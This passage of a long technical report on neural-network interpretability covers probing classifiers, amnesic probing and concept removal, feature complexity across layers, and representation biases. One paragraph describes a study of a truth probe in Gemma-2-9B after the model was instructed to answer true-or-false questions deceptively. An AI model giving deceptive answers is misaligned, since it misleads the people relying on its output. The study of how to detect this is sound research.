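where W is the best linear map from feature to representation and the sums run over held-out inputs. In the example, a explains 50% of the variance of (y, a) and about 0.01% of the variance of (y, 0.01a). It explains none of the variance of (y, b), because a is independent of y and of b taken singly. It also explains none of y alone. This measure can therefore detect shrinking, but it can't tell re-encoding from erasure.

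A feature can also be important while explaining only a small share of a layer's variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to output two features of 32 input bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on held-out inputs. Yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the penultimate layer. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature, so someone looking at it would miss the hard feature, which the network needs for half of its task.

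More training data can help a probe decode a shrunk feature, depending on where the noise comes from. Suppose one activation is c and another is c + 0.01a, where c is some other feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. On its own, the second activation is nearly useless for predicting a, because c acts as noise. But a probe that sees both can subtract the first from the second and recover a exactly. In a layer with hundreds of activations, the probe may need many examples to find a combination that cancels the noise. If the noise is fresh for every input, as with rounding errors, the probe can't subtract it, and more training data won't raise the accuracy above 52%.

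With 100 test inputs, 52% accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing. It takes about 2,500 inputs for the gap between 52% and 50% to reach two standard errors, so a shrunk feature could easily look erased in a small experiment.

### Why decodable does not mean used

The training loss depends only on the network's output, so if the output gives a feature zero weight, the loss is the same whether or not the feature is present. A feature may therefore stay decodable because nothing in training removed it. Interpretability researchers now generally accept this, and papers such as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) include it as background.

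Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on tasks for which a feature could not be useful. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Ravichander and colleagues trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 out of 393,000. Tense was then the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. They trained another set on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the results for one of their four types of network, where chance is 50%.

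| Feature | Probe accuracy, feature varied in training | Probe accuracy, feature constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In twelve comparisons, covering four types of network and three features, making the feature useless never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points, and in two of them accuracy rose slightly. Much of the information the probes decoded came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors were initialized randomly instead, accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%, but whether tense had varied in training still hardly affected accuracy.

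Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial version in which the irrelevant feature was pure noise. The network compared the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's, and half the strings had a c inserted at random after the first letter. A probe detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with smaller representations, although those networks performed the task equally well. Spare capacity may be one reason networks encode features that the task doesn't require.

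### Removing a feature to see what changes

These experiments show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses a feature, but they don't show which features a given network uses. Finding that out requires changing the representation and observing the output. If the layer contains (y, a) and the output ignores a, then flipping a leaves the output unchanged.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical feature at the last layer and deleted the direction the probe had found. For a probe direction u of length one, the new representation is

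h′ = h − (u·h)u

They then fitted a new probe to what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common value. This is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Then they passed the altered representation on and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal, because the input in this version of the test included the word it had to predict.

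Any large change to a representation can do damage, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, feature removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
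| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with over 80% accuracy, against a baseline of 59%. Yet deleting this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better, so BERT does not use it at that layer. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions, so BERT apparently does use that information. Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion hurt BERT's predictions, though six features are too few to say much about the strength of the relationship.

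A feature that has no effect on one layer's output may still have mattered in earlier layers. With the word to be predicted masked, BERT's predictions got worse when Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from its middle layers.

They also found that later layers could often rebuild deleted information. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP deletes only what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinearly encoded copy can survive. A network can therefore still use a feature on which a linear probe scores at chance. For example, a linear probe fails to decode country from the text classifier's second layer, yet the network outputs country correctly.

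Interventions on re-encoded features are also ambiguous. If the layer contains (y, b), an experimenter can flip a = y XOR b by flipping either y or b. Flipping y changes the output and flipping b does not, so the result depends on which of the two the experimenter holds fixed.

### What if the removal damages something else?

The main objection to amnesic probing is that the deleted direction may encode more than the feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this can happen even when some activations encode only the feature and predict it perfectly.

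As a small example, suppose a layer has two activations, m and p, and the network outputs the sign of m without using p. Six inputs, all equally common, give (m, p) the values (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, −2) and their negatives (−1, −1), (−1, −3), (−1, 2). We fit a probe for the sign of p to find out whether the network uses it.

The activation p is enough to classify every input correctly. But a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest input, also uses m. With p alone, the nearest inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at distance 1. In both, m and p have the same sign, so giving m some weight increases the margin. The best direction is (1, 2), with a margin of 3/√5 ≈ 1.34. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the same direction if it trains for long enough.

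Deleting that direction changes m:

| Input (m, p) | m after deleting the probe's direction | m after deleting the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| (1, 3) | −0.40 | 0.49 |
| (1, −2) | 1.60 | 1.30 |

The mirror images change the same way, with signs reversed. In the middle column, the input (1, 3) and its mirror image end up on the wrong side of zero. The network's accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, so we would wrongly conclude that it had been using p.

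Elazar and colleagues had a second control for collateral damage. They gave the true value of the deleted feature back to the network, retrained the part after the deletion, and checked whether performance recovered. This control fails to detect the damage in this example, because a retrained output given the sign of p could combine it with what remains of m and get all six inputs right again. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can make up for damage to unrelated features.

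Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They trained classifiers only on texts with a single value of a feature, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it, and then ran INLP to remove it. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the feature was whether a sentence contained a negation such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, enough rounds of INLP left the classifier no better than chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded each time that it relied on negation.

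Researchers have tried to rescue the approach in two replies. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiment on three of the six features, using methods that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection, for example, deletes one direction per value of the feature. That direction is the difference between the average representation of inputs with that value and the average representation of all other inputs.

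| Feature | INLP | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the rerun of INLP, random deletions lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words more than targeted ones did for two of the three features, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the features. With mean projection, targeted deletion always lowered accuracy more, and random deletion barely changed it. BERT does seem to use all three features, but much less than the original figures suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 15 points instead of the original 87.

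Mean projection reduces the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified but does not eliminate it. In the example with m and p, the difference of means points along (1, 6), which contains less of m than the probe's direction does. All six inputs then stay on the correct side, as the last column shows, but m still changes. No method can hide p completely while leaving m intact, because m itself predicts the sign of p for four of the six inputs. The cleanest solution is to use inputs in which the two features vary independently, which is easy with generated images and much harder with natural text.

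The other reply is to change a feature's value instead of deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". The choice should depend on the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", not of "keys". They used separate probes to measure how thoroughly each method changed the subject's number (completeness) and how well it preserved the other noun's number (selectivity), both on a scale from 0 to 1.

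| Method, at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the number (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Swap singular and plural, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Swap singular and plural, best nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The linear swap uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the representation to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that it works better because it matches a change that can occur in real sentences. One can replace "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with no number. They add that their probes were never trained on representations with the number deleted, which may have made deletion look less complete than it was. In the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, nonlinear swaps were more reliable than linear ones. This may be because these layers encode number less linearly, so that a linear intervention changes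 only part of the encoding.

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, much of that direction may have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke a layer's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Only 12 of the 100 components best aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting components in both groups changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components found only in the probe's group changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

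Part of this gap arises because the ranking by alignment doesn't account for how active a component is, and deleting an inactive component has no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered activity, choosing components by their contribution to the probe, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as deleting those chosen by alignment alone.

### The same dispute about brains

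Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity before anyone applied them to artificial networks, and they have had a similar argument about the results. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe an assumption they call the *decoder's dictum*, which holds that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By "represents" they mean that the activity carries the information and that the brain uses it. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier will exploit any difference between conditions, including differences the brain never uses.

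Most neurons in the brain region V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of visual motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Neuroscientists regard V5/MT+ as specialised for motion. Yet in one brain-scanning experiment, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. This is probably due to a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which shows up in scans but has little to do with how neurons encode motion. If we judged by decoding accuracy alone, we would wrongly conclude that V1 is the more specialised for motion.

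Failures to decode can also mislead. Recordings from single neurons in macaque monkeys showed that certain face-processing regions strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of those regions because the scans were too coarse.

A classifier can also succeed when the brain uses a different code from the one the experimenter assumes. The simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because a systematic rule connects the two, so it doesn't show that the binary code uses decimals.

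Some neuroscientists defend linear decoding because a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next neuron could read whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers can exploit information that the brain cannot. They think successful decoding shows only that the information is latent in the activity, not that the brain uses it or even could use it. They want evidence that connects decoding to behaviour. In one experiment, researchers could decode a shape's category from two visual areas, but decoding matched people's performance in only one of them, succeeding when they answered correctly and failing when they answered wrongly. Ritchie and colleagues consider this useful evidence but not proof, because a region's activity may correlate with the information that drives behaviour without driving behaviour itself. They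 put more trust in models that predict behaviour from the arrangement of activity patterns. For example, people respond faster to stimuli whose patterns lie further from a classifier's boundary.

Some of these problems disappear in artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation exactly, so a coarse measurement cannot hide a feature or create a spurious one. They can also change a representation much more precisely than they can change activity in a brain. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that even a successful intervention does not establish the mechanism. If removing part-of-speech information from an early layer harms a language model, the layer that processes this information may be several layers later.

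## At which layers do simple and complex features become decodable?

Each probe so far looked for a feature chosen in advance, such as shape or part of speech. These probes show where that one feature is decodable, but not whether simple features in general become decodable earlier than complex ones. Answering that requires a large sample of features and a complexity score for each. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored them all.

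### Scoring 10,000 features

The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 channels. To allow for superposition, Fel and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 10,000 overlapping directions, ten per class, to the layer's activations on 1.2 million photographs. Each photograph's representation is then approximately a sum

h(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀₀

where the d's are the directions and the z's, none of them negative, are the feature values for that photograph. When Fel and colleagues replaced the real activations with these sums, the network's predictions stayed the same more than 99% of the time. The features have no names at this stage. People named them afterwards, from images generated to activate them strongly.

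To score a feature, Fel and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict its value z. Because z is a number and not a category, the probe is a linear regression that assumes Gaussian errors with a fixed variance of one half. Its log loss is then the squared error plus a constant. The V-information, or the loss that the layer saves, simplifies to Var(z) · R², where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the probe explains. The complexity score is one minus the average over the n layers:

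K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σₗ Var(z) · R²ₗ

If every feature has a variance of about 1, K is one minus the mean R². A feature that every layer makes easy to read scores near 0, and a feature that only the last layers make readable scores near 1, so a higher K means a more complex feature. (One sentence in the paper's main text has this backwards, but the formula and the appendix agree.)

Here is the calculation for two invented features in a network with five layers:

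| R² at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Whiskers | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

K is an average, so different curves can produce the same score. A feature with R² values of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 also has a K of 0.70, although it is far more decodable from the first layer than from the next three. K also depends on how the feature is scaled. A feature with a variance of 0.5 could not score below 0.5 even if it were perfectly decodable from every layer. Fel and colleagues say that variances are typically around 1, and the scores they observed lay between 0 and 1.

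### From sky to whiskers

Because 10,000 features are too many to inspect by eye, Fel and colleagues sorted them into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the range of complexity scores. The simple features were sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and, less predictably, watermarks. Trademarks, poor image quality and parts of people scored in the middle. The model had features for parts of people even though ImageNet has no class for people. Ears and curves were complex, and whiskers and insect legs scored highest. Both are thin filaments, which image models are known to trace badly.

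When Fel and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, the values of complex features changed more than those of simple ones. Complex features were also less redundant, in that hiding some of the layer's neurons damaged them more. Redundancy connects K to a different measure of complexity. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) merges neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights and counts how many remain. This count describes a whole layer, and it rises and then falls with depth. That is compatible with complex features appearing late, because a late layer can have fewer distinct features that are each harder to compute.

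All 10,000 features come from the penultimate layer, so the dictionary cannot include a feature that an early layer computes and a later one erases. The scores measure when the surviving features become decodable, not how many others were erased.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons at every layer of a ResNet-50 and four vision transformers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer on. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose each neuron's label from 20,000 common words, based on the images that activated it most. They kept only the labels that fitted better than average for their layer. Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four transformers, and "green" labelled 19 neurons in one of them, but almost no colour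 labels remained by the last layer. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. The ResNet-50 followed much the same order.

Transformers are more informative here than convolutional networks, whose early layers see only a small part of the image and so could hardly respond to whole objects. A transformer's first layer can use the whole image, yet transformers still represent colours first. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts need several nonlinear steps whatever the architecture.

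Colour can remain decodable even after colour neurons are lost. Fel and colleagues found colour directions in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, where objects are the most common neuron label. A linear probe can read a direction as well as it can read a single neuron, even if the direction combines hundreds of neurons and none of them responds mainly to colour.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids this problem by labelling directions at every layer. Its annotators described about 6,600 directions that sparse autoencoders had extracted from three vision transformers. In the main example, colours and lines were again common in early layers, and objects in late ones. One early feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls inside a single patch. A middle-layer feature responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

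Fel and colleagues label curves as complex features, but the transformer study finds curve detectors in the second layer, each tuned to one angle. "Curve" may mean different things in the two studies. Detecting a bent edge within a small area takes little computation, whereas a direction at the end of a ResNet may respond to the curved outline of a large object. The architectures also differ, and neither study scored the other's features, so the disagreement is unresolved.

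### How simple features reach the last layer

If the first few layers can already compute a colour feature, something has to preserve it until the penultimate layer. In a plain network, every layer in between would have to copy it through its own weights. A ResNet has a shortcut, because each block adds its result to its input:

fₗ₊₁(x) = fₗ(x) + gₗ(fₗ(x))

The first term, the *residual branch*, copies the input, and the second, the *main branch*, computes something new. A feature passes through the block unchanged if the main branch adds nothing along the feature's direction.

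Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. At each block, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how closely the activations in each branch matched the feature's final values. CKA is high when pairs of images with similar activations also have similar final values. For simple features, the residual branch carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards. Fel and colleagues describe these features as "teleported" to the end. For complex features, the match improved gradually in both branches, as each block added to what earlier blocks had built.

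Activations with high variance dominate CKA, so a complex feature that takes up a small part of a layer will score low even if a probe could read it well. Fel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with V-information, on a different ResNet-50 and with a new dictionary. The overall pattern was the same, although in the early blocks the main branch carried a good deal of information about simple features. Both analyses measure only where information is. Fel and colleagues did not cut a residual branch to see whether simple features then failed to reach the end of the network, so the evidence for transport is correlational.

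### Complex features also appear later in training

Fel and colleagues next asked when in training each feature appears. They trained the network for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and tried to predict the final feature values from the penultimate layer's activations after each epoch. A feature's lateness is one minus its average V-information over epochs, the same formula as K with epochs in place of layers. The correlation between lateness and K was close to 0.5. Features that need more layers tend to appear later, but complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

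We would expect some of that correlation even if training did not favour simple features. Colour can be decoded from networks with random weights, so a colour feature is probably decodable at the first epoch without any learning. For features that must be learned, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a complex one is worth its added complexity only once there is enough data.

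Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution, positive or negative, to a class score. This contribution can be calculated exactly because the class scores are a linear function of the penultimate layer. Just after the first epoch, importance had no clear relationship with complexity, but by the end of training the network relied mostly on simple features.

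This is a tendency with many exceptions. Importance is averaged over photographs, which favors features present in many of them, like sky, over features that are decisive in a few. Features of animals were relatively complex, and Fel and colleagues count them among the more predictive ones. Although each complex feature contributed little by itself, removing them step by step, starting with the most complex, noticeably reduced the network's accuracy.

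Fel and colleagues then extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. Average complexity rose quickly and levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% of features fell during training. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into the layers nearest the input. On this view, the network first finds some way to compute a useful feature and later finds a shorter way to compute it.

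The average complexity of the top 1% could also have fallen without any individual feature becoming simpler. Each epoch has its own dictionary, so the top 1% at epoch 80 need not be the same features as the top 1% at epoch 10. The output may have shifted its weight from complex features to simple ones that had been readable from early layers all along. The change in the relationship between importance and complexity suggests that some shift of this kind took place. Following individual features across epochs and checking whether the K of each one falls would distinguish between the two explanations.

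If features move to earlier layers, K cannot be a property of the feature alone. Fel and colleagues intend K to measure how much computation a feature needs, but a probe on layer 3 measures only what this network has made readable by that layer. The two quantities are the same if every layer makes every feature as readable as a network of that depth could. Fel and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable because training pushes a network towards representations that a linear classifier can use. They concede that it fails early in training, when the network uses more layers than necessary to compute some features.

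It can also fail in a fully trained network. The second layer of the small text classifier encodes country nonlinearly, so K would be computed as if that layer contained no information about country. Errors of this kind always raise K, so a low K is good evidence that a feature is simple, but a high K may mean only that the network encodes the feature in a form that linear probes can't decode.

### Equally decodable, unequally represented

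K measures how readable a feature is, not how much of a layer's activity it accounts for. The follow-up paper *Representation biases* examined the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to report one input bit (the easy feature) and whether four others have an odd sum (the hard one). It found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's penultimate layer and the hard one about 5%, although the network always reported both correctly.

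These figures are the encoder's R² from the last section. For a feature with two equally common values, it has a simple geometric meaning. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of inputs with each value. Then

R² = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (4 × total variance)

A feature that explains ten times as much variance as another therefore has averages about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that these distances matter to the output. They could reverse the network's answer about one feature on every input, without changing its answer about the other, by adding a multiple of m₁ − m₀ to the representation. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change to the representation.

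The imbalance grew during training. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature. The variance explained also depended on frequency. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less than an equally difficult one present in half of them, even though the network learned both perfectly.

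### Why the gap narrows but does not close

The easy feature dominates even when the network learns the hard one first. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, and then added the easy one. The hard feature accounted for more of the variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The easy feature finished well ahead, though by less than when the networks learned both together.

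The rest of the explanation is how a network computes a nonlinear feature. In the two-bit network from the start of this report, the first layer contains h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a), and its only purpose is to compute a XOR b. When XOR is 0, the representation is always (0, 0). When XOR is 1, it is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with an average of (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance between the averages is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.375, so R² = 0.5 / (4 × 0.375) = 1/3. The other two thirds of the variance come from the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is unrelated to the value of XOR. The alternative layer, with units for a AND b and a OR b, also gives one third, whereas a layer that only copied an easy bit would give 100% for that bit.

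To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues also measured how much variance the hard feature's four input bits explain in any form. They gave each of the 16 possible bit patterns its own indicator in the regression. Any function of the four bits is linear in those indicators, so the regression captures every intermediate step that uses only those bits.

| | Counting only the hard feature's value | Counting all 16 input patterns |
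|---|---|---|
| Both features learned together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature learned first | Easy feature ahead by less | No gap, or hard feature slightly ahead |

The gap closes only with both changes. However, the second column overstates the hard feature's role. In an untrained network, the 16 patterns already explain more variance than the easy feature, so some of what they capture is left over from the random weights and plays no part in computing the answer.

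### Architectures that reverse the pattern

Simple features often have an advantage over complex ones, but not always. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets and convolutional networks without residual connections to classify an object's colour, texture and shape at once. Both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. At the last pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in the networks without residual connections, but shape explained the most in the ResNets.

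Lampinen and colleagues suspect that residual connections favour features that depend on a large area of the image, but two of their other results complicate this. Adding residual connections to the networks with binary inputs did not weaken the advantage of the easy feature. When the images contained two extra objects that the network had to ignore, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

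The ranking can also change between layers of the same network. Lampinen and colleagues trained encoder-decoder transformers to describe strings of nested brackets. At the end of the encoder, the feature that explained the most variance was how deeply the brackets were nested. Just before the output, it was the type of the first bracket, which was the simplest feature. The training method can matter too. Simple networks trained to convergence with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

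### What variance hides from other methods

Many methods for studying representations look for large sources of variance, so they find easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. They point out that sparse autoencoders have the same bias, because they are trained to minimise reconstruction error, and low-variance features contribute little to it. Fel and colleagues' dictionary also minimises reconstruction error, so complex features with little variance may be missing from its 10,000 features even though they reach the penultimate layer.

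*Representation biases* shows that comparisons between networks are also biased, because a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. The paper warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that give strong signals and overlook others that matter just as much to behaviour.

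"Bias" is arguably the wrong word, since the network does compute the two features differently, and the difference has real effects, such as how large a perturbation it takes to change the answer. *Representation biases* accepts much of this, but mainly argues that researchers draw biased conclusions when they treat variance as a measure of importance. Bakhtiari (2024), in a blog response to the original study, accepts that such imbalances exist in brains as well as artificial networks, and asks how they affect whatever reads the representation next. The original study partly answers this question by showing that new classifiers trained on the network's representations leaned towards the easy feature when both features strongly predicted the label.

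Changing the measure does not solve the problem. Cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, gave similar results. Ignoring variance altogether would give noise the same weight as signal, and most of the layer is noise in this sense, because a network with two outputs can use at most two of the layer's dimensions to compute them. Interventions help confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another.

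*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of the problem. This technique allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting them. A linear probe would find nothing at any intermediate step, even though the calculation is correct. Such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, which may be one reason why learned networks tend to use more readable formats.

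The paper recommends first listing everything the system does, then looking for the representations responsible for each item. In the two-feature network, this would quickly reveal the hard feature, because the easy one cannot account for half of the outputs. This method is much harder to apply to a brain, or to any network whose features nobody has listed in advance.

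## Does training remove features that the task does not need?

When a network learns to name an object's colour, the object's shape usually becomes harder to decode from the last layers than it was before training, but decoding accuracy rarely falls to chance. The clearest evidence comes from generated images, because researchers can make sure that shape does not predict colour. Results are less uniform for networks trained on photographs, where some features that do not define the label become harder to decode in later layers and others become easier.

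### Training on one feature and probing for the others

Hermann and Lampinen used two sets of generated images. The Trifeature set contains the coloured, textured shapes described earlier, each rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random in the image. The Navon set, named after the psychologist David Navon, contains large letters built from small ones. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each combination of a large letter and a different small letter appears at five positions, which makes 3,250 images.

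Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to report one feature while the others varied independently of it, and repeated each experiment with five splits of the data. For each task, the classes the network learned excluded three values of each feature, which left seven classes for Trifeature and 23 for Navon. Chance accuracy is therefore 1/7 = 14.3% for Trifeature and 1/23 = 4.3% for Navon. In AlexNet, they fitted linear probes to the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. In ResNet-50, they fitted probes to the output of the last convolutional layer, both before and after the network averages each channel over the image.

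Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode in both architectures, followed by shape and then texture. On the Navon images, probes on the untrained ResNet-50 identified each letter about 25% of the time before pooling and slightly less often after it.

| | Target feature | Non-target features |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the untrained network | Higher, unless already near 100% | Lower |
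| Compared with chance | Far above | Above |
| Through AlexNet's upper layers | High at every layer | Lower at each successive layer |

Hermann and Lampinen asked whether networks suppress irrelevant information or just ignore it, and the answer is that they partly suppress it. But the probes in these image experiments were all linear, so the networks may have shrunk or re-encoded the non-target features without erasing them. Hermann and Lampinen also seem to report each probe's accuracy on the same images they used to choose it from 36 settings and 250 epochs. This could raise a useless probe's accuracy a point or two above chance, but it matters little for the comparison with untrained networks, whose probes had the same advantage.

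Hermann and Lampinen also computed how dissimilar each network's representations of every pair of images were, and correlated these dissimilarities between networks. The correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape, 0.41 between two trained on texture, and 0.62 between two untrained networks. A network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature. We would expect this if training on each task enhances that task's feature and suppresses the others.

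### Some of the loss happens without training

Because accuracy falls through AlexNet's fully connected layers even with random weights, a downward curve in a trained network mixes the effect of depth with the effect of training. Let U be the accuracy at a layer of the untrained network and T the accuracy at the same layer after training. Then between an early and a late layer,

T_late − T_early = (U_late − U_early) + [(T_late − U_late) − (T_early − U_early)]

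The first bracket is the change that the architecture causes by itself. The second is the change in suppression. Here is an invented example:

| Accuracy for shape | Early layer | Late layer | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Trained on colour | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| Effect of training | −10 | −20 | −10 |

The trained network loses 30 points between the layers, but 20 of those points are lost even without training. Training also removes 10 points at the early layer. Someone who examined only the trained network would attribute too much of the loss between the layers to training and miss the loss at the early layer.

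*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar comparison in nine ImageNet networks without choosing a particular feature to decode. It takes small patches of the input to a convolutional layer, passes them through trained or random weights, and measures how well a linear decoder can reconstruct them from the output. In seven of the networks, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first trained layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

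How much of its input a layer loses depends largely on architecture. A layer loses more when its input varies along many dimensions and it has few channels to represent them. In ResNet-50, the layers that expand the number of channels lose almost nothing at any depth. The difference between trained and random weights varied across architectures, and training seems to have effects that both increase and reduce the loss. Giving a random layer the trained layer's singular vectors, the directions its weights pick out, tended to make the input easier to recover. Giving it the trained singular values, which set how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, made recovery harder. These figures measure how much each layer loses of its own input, not how much information about the original photograph survives.

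### Why an unneeded feature can be costly

The loss does not penalize a network for keeping a feature that the output ignores. But a narrow layer may not have room for a feature that no output needs.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, studied this question in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the hidden layer has four dimensions. When they trained the network to reconstruct every feature except one, B, B's contribution to the hidden layer could still weaken.

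Interference explains why. Suppose the hidden layer is h = e_A x_A + e_B x_B + …, where x_A and x_B are the feature values and e_A and e_B their directions. If we leave out the final ReLU, the output for A is

u·h = (u·e_A) x_A + (u·e_B) x_B + …

When B is present and A is absent, the second term is an error. Training on A alone can reduce this error by shrinking the part of e_B along u. With 15 outputs reading from four dimensions, e_B will almost certainly affect some of them whichever way it points. In a wider layer, e_B could point in a direction that no output reads, and would then cause no error.

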